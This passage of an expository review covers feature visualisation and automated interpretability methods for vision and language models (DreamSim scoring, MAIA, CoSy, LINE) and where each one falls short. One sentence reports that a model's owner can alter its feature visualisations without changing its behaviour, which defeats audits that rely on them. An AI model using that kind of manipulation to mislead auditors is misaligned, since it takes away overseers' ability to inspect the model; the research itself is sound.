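Knowing more about the unit often doesn't help a viewer tell $f$ from $g$. Both functions are piecewise affine, non-decreasing and convex, so knowing that the unit has these properties doesn't rule out either one. A small neural network can compute either function exactly. Knowing that training found the best possible function for some dataset doesn't help either if the viewer doesn't know the dataset, because it is possible to construct a dataset for which $f$ is best and another for which $g$ is.

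A low enough limit on the function's steepness does help. In the one-pixel example, $g$ has a slope of about 99 in its last hundredth. If the viewer knows that the slope never exceeds 1, only $f(x) = x$ fits the two extremes. But once slopes of 2 are possible, the guarantee is again no better than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues point out that low steepness goes together with resistance to adversarial examples. This fits the finding that people did better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from most other networks, although the theorem doesn't show that low steepness was the reason.

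With more than one pixel, even a unit that only computes a weighted sum can defeat the viewer. Consider two units:

$$a(x) = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1 \qquad b(x) = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

Both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.1. This is a small version of the bird-and-branch problem. The synthetic image contains two things that raise the activation, but it doesn't show that one matters nine times as much as the other.

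A regulariser can help here by limiting the length of the image instead of the value of each pixel. The best image is then proportional to the weights, as it was for the earlier unit with weights of 3 and 4, so the images for $a$ and $b$ would look different. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception for weighted sums, but it doesn't extend to networks in general.

### Trained units are not arbitrary

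The theorem is about guarantees, which a single counterexample can break. It doesn't establish how often such cases occur among units that ordinary training produces. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, and that many similar functions would also work. But they acknowledge that they can't say how likely such functions are. They leave this as an open problem, which would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

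People's above-chance predictions from synthetic images don't contradict the theorem, because a viewer's way of reading the images can suit one unit and fail on another with the same images. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the no-free-lunch principle, since a viewer who does better than chance on one function must do worse on another. That is true over all possible functions, but it does no harm if training never produces the functions on which the viewer would fail. However, nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance whether a unit suits the viewer's way of reading.

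The theorem also covers errors on every possible image, while most users care only about photographs. In the proof, the two functions differ most halfway between the extreme inputs, which for real images would be a blend of two synthetic pictures. Considering only photographs wouldn't make the method reliable for networks in general, because a flexible enough network could differ on photographs instead. But knowledge about photographs and training, which the theorem leaves out, could make the predictions better than the theorem guarantees.

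Geirhos and colleagues tested whether simpler units are easier to understand, as their theory suggests they should be. They took 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people predicted activations. For each unit, they started a search from each of 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle by which the search changed direction from step to step. People did better on units whose searches turned less at the start (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their scores). The relationship was weaker when the calculation included all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search from a straight line, showed almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues rightly call the evidence preliminary.

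### What happens below the maximum

In practice, researchers usually look at several synthetic images for a unit, rather than just two, and at the photographs that activate it most. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to collections of strongly activating images, including photographs, because two simple functions can share five or ten peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks.

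However, the choice of added photographs matters. Ten more inputs near $x = 1$ might not distinguish $f$ from $g$, but one at $x = 0.9$ would if the researcher also saw its activation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) takes this approach, dividing the range from zero to a feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampling photographs from each, alongside the synthetic images. The weighted sampling of Zhou and colleagues similarly replaces the single maximum with a distribution of images.

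Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the less extreme inputs matter. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly they activated the channel and calculated how much of its total effect came from the top of the ranking:

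| Photographs included | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs have over seven times as much effect each as the average photograph, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the total comes from the other photographs. The measure may exaggerate this somewhat, because it adds up the sizes of all changes, whether they help or harm the network, and so includes tiny accidental changes on thousands of weakly activating photographs. But even if part of the total is noise, a description based on 15 photographs clearly leaves out a lot.

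The less extreme photographs can also show something different. One unit in the last block of the network responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A viewer who saw only the strongest photographs would miss the dogs, and activation maximisation would probably miss them too. Another unit responded to birds at all levels of activation, but to different kinds at different levels. The first unit is much more like $g$ in the proof than like $f$, because its strongest responses are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

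Nor does the maximum show how often a unit is active, as Szokalski and Modrzejewski found with their diffusion-model latents.

### Exploration and confirmation

On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also recommend combining it with other methods, including photographs.

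The work on curve detectors followed this order and used the drawn curves and the hand-built network as confirmation. Computing more synthetic images and finding more curves would have taught the researchers little about how the units respond to ordinary photographs, because all the images would have come from the same end of the range.

*Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), an applied study of networks that classify tissue samples, already describes its images in similarly modest terms. It treats them as "conceptual representations" specific to a model and its data, not as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

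Feature visualisations most need independent confirmation when the person studying a model did not train it. Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's owner can alter its feature visualisations without changing its ordinary behaviour, so an audit can't rely on them alone.

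## Replacing the human viewer with an automated judge

At one minute per unit, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work, to look at a million units. A million is a realistic number, since the sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, have about 426,000 latents.

An automated judge could take over rating how clear a unit's images are, naming the feature they show, and checking a name against the unit's measured activations. These tasks can give conflicting results. For example, nine photographs of birds on branches look very clear, and "birds" is a natural name for them, but only the unit's activations on other images can reveal that it responds to branches.

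### A similarity model takes the forced-choice test

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) kept the two-photograph task but replaced the human viewer with DreamSim, a model fine-tuned to match people's judgements of how similar two images look.

Call the strongly activating references $E^+$, the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and the two photographs $q^+$ (the right answer) and $q^-$. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. The program computes how much better each photograph fits the strong references than the weak ones,

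$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

and turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}$$

The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials for the same unit. For example, if $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. With $\alpha = 6.25$, $p$ is 87%. (The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but similarities between −1 and 1 would then limit the score to 65%, and the reported scores reach 99%. Presumably 0.16 is a divisor, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 6.25.)

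The scores agree well with the human responses from the nine-network study, with a correlation of 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The human scores are noisy because each rests on about 30 responses, and in a simulation the highest achievable correlation for units was about 0.82. The network result is less impressive than it looks, because LPIPS, an older similarity measure, also reached 0.98 for networks but only about 0.5 for units.

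Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the predictions on 236 new participants. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, from those not yet tested. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85, probably higher than it would have been without the choice of extreme units.

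*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) applied the validated score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Its project page estimates that human raters would have cost around a billion dollars. The computation took roughly 1,000 hours on graphics processors. GoogLeNet was the most interpretable network by this score, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference in score between a layer's own units and sparse autoencoder latents.

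An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units responded strongly to colour. So a good score means that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, and doesn't imply that the network has learned anything. Like people, DreamSim can succeed by matching whole scenes or by elimination.

All the main results use dataset examples. The paper covers synthetic images only in an appendix, where the correlation with human scores is 0.95 for network averages. It gives no correlation for individual units, and the LPIPS result shows that the correlation for network averages is a poor guide to the one for individual units. I would not yet rely on this score to judge the synthetic images for a particular unit.

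*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also rates clarity without a human viewer. It converts a unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, uses these vectors to measure clarity and polysemanticity, and compares the measures with human perception in user studies.

### Scoring latents without a description

For language models, the usual automated score combines all three jobs. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a language model writes an explanation of each latent, a second step tests how well the explanation predicts activations, and the results are averaged. If the score is low, it's hard to tell whether the latent is confusing or the explanation is bad.

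In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, published at ICLR in 2026, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measure how interpretable a latent is without using an explanation of it. A judge sees five short texts, four of which activate the latent about equally strongly, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65% accuracy, or 78% when the activating texts came from the strongest activations.

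Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two people agreed with each other at 0.87, and Claude agreed with one of them at 0.86 and the other at 0.69. The two people had also designed the task, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with outsiders. A method that takes much less compute, and only measures whether a small embedding model places activating texts close together, had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores.

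In a variation, all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different level. A Llama model picked out a weakly activating text among very strong ones 51% of the time, so a latent's strongest examples often differ visibly from its weak ones. The less extreme photographs showed the same problem in vision networks.

### Putting the pictures into words

The simplest way to name a feature is to caption the images that activate it. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cut photographs into a four-by-four grid and had a vision-language model caption every patch. A language model, Gemma, was given the captions for five photographs and a latent's activations, and named the common concept. It then predicted the activation of each patch in ten other photographs, using only that name and the patch captions. The score is the correlation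 between predicted and real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues gave two latents to both Gemma and human participants. Gemma scored 0.66 ("branches") and 0.88 ("water"), while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. But these were favourable cases, as average scores across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and dataset ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Larger language models didn't help much. Gemma 4 models with 4 billion, 12 billion and 26 billion parameters scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33 respectively. The researchers point out that captions discard visual information, so a low score may be due to the captioner. The agreement between Gemma's scores and people's was 0.62, but with only 14 images the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

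In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) explain a classifier's prediction by finding the six units that contributed most to it and using MACO to compute a synthetic image that activates them together. Their method then translates the classifier's activations for that image into CLIP's feature space and picks the closest of 130 candidate descriptions. For one photograph of a cat, their method gave "whisker spots", while an older method that used the whole photograph gave "cushions". For a vision transformer, the synthetic image kept the original label 11% of the time when the method used ordinary neurons and 99% of the time when it used sparse autoencoder latents.

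This is a good use of a synthetic image because the image leaves out the cushions. The list of candidate descriptions is a serious restriction, though. A language model generates 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a vision-language model generates the other 30 from the photograph and the class. If the classifier relies on something that isn't on the list, the method wrongly returns the closest description that is.

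### An agent that runs experiments

A captioner can't tell whether a unit responds to the bird or the branch if every image contains both. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that can make new images to test such possibilities separately. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write small programs that run its experiments. It usually begins with the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, measures the unit's activations and revises the hypothesis. For example, it put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse. Because a model that has proposed a hypothesis may be biased toward confirming it, MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the hypothesis, to describe the images.

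The team tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. They generated new images from its descriptions and measured whether the images activated the units. MAIA's descriptions did better than those of MILAN, an older captioner, and often about as well as those of human experts using the same tools.

They also built 85 artificial units with known answers, such as "stripes", "trains or instruments", or a dog only when there is a leash. Human judges saw the right answer and chose the closer of two descriptions. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to the experts' only 53% of the time. However, all the answers were simple concepts that an object detector could find from a written name, so these units were easier to describe than many real ones.

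MAIA did worse when it lost either the photographs or the ability to generate images. Even with both, it sometimes tried to confirm its own hypothesis or drew conclusions from too few images, and Rott Shaham and colleagues say it needs human supervision. Later systems have kept the design. Li and colleagues built their self-reflective agent on MAIA's tools, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, and *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version on local models to label sparse autoencoder latents.

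### Checking a name against activations

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) turned the last step into a general test for any description of a unit. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores, the AUC, is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control photograph does. If two generated pictures have activations of 2 and 5 and two controls have 1 and 3, the generated picture has the higher activation in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A meaningless description should score about 0.5.

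For output units, where the right name is known, correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random names 0.44 to 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then scored descriptions of hidden units from the second-to-last layers of six networks. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, often no better than a random name. CLIP-Dissect, which matches activating photographs to words, averaged 0.78 to 0.95. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the generator, because a description like "white areas" is hard to draw.

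More recent describers do much better on this test. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to propose a name for a unit, generates five images from the name and measures the unit's average activation. The scores go back to the language model, which proposes another name, for ten rounds. In one case, the loop moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. LINE's average AUC over six networks was 0.95. On the image encoder DINOv3, it scored 0.94, while CLIP-Dissect and another older method scored 0.76.

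But LINE searches for names whose generated images activate the unit, and CoSy scores names by the same criterion. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested whether an image's similarity to the name, as measured by SigLIP, predicts how strongly the image activates the unit. LINE's correlations averaged only about 0.03 to 0.08. This was still the best overall result, although another method beat it on both networks trained to recognise scenes. SigLIP must account for some of this weakness, and a feature that rarely appears can't produce a high correlation over mostly irrelevant images. Even so, a name can score well on CoSy and predict little of the unit's activation on most images.

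Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a unit responds to all pets. Generated pictures of dogs will activate it just as well as pictures of pets in general, so CoSy can't tell that "dog" is too narrow. The opposite test, which asks whether the name fits the most activating images, can't tell that "animal" is too broad. A measure that counts both kinds of error does distinguish them:

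| Name | Share of named images that activate the unit | Share of activating images that fit the name | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The figures are for six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably gave a lower score when they removed half of the correct labels or added wrong ones. Both of CoSy's scores failed, as did correlation when calculated only on the images that activate a unit most strongly and some random ones, which is how Chiaburu and colleagues chose their test photographs. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that shortcuts in the structure of public evaluation data can also inflate the scores of explanations.

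### A feature that nobody would recognise

Automating the clarity rating doesn't remove the dependence on human perception. DreamSim is useful because it agrees with people, and Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable only if a person can intuitively understand it. The AI models that rated EnergyDPS images alongside people also depend on human perception, because they reproduce human judgement, including its mistakes, with less human effort.

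Naming units depends on people less directly, because vision-language models learn from captions and are limited to the words available to them. Words may be enough to describe many units. *Letting the neural code speak* (Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas, 2026) described neurons in a macaque's visual cortex in words and generated images from the descriptions. In visual area V4, these images drove 96.1% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Words were less good at capturing what suppresses neurons in the primary visual cortex.

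Checking a proposed name against activations is different because the result depends on the unit's response. If pictures of weightlifting leave a unit inactive, the name "weightlifting" is wrong no matter how many people or models find it convincing. But the check can only test names that have already been proposed, and it needs an image generator that can depict what they describe.

A unit might respond to a faint grid left by image compression, too weak for anyone to see. Its top photographs would have no visible theme, so DreamSim would probably score near chance, and the unit would count as uninterpretable. A captioner might suggest "outdoor scenes", and CoSy would probably reject that. None of these methods would find the grid, although the unit's behaviour is simple enough to describe in a few lines of code.

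An agent like MAIA could write that code, but it wouldn't get the idea from looking at photographs. Activation maximisation might find the grid, since it follows the derivatives whether or not the result is visible, but the regularisers that make synthetic images readable would tend to remove it. A researcher would have to search without them, add the resulting pattern to ordinary photographs and measure whether the activation rises, which doesn't require anyone to recognise the pattern.
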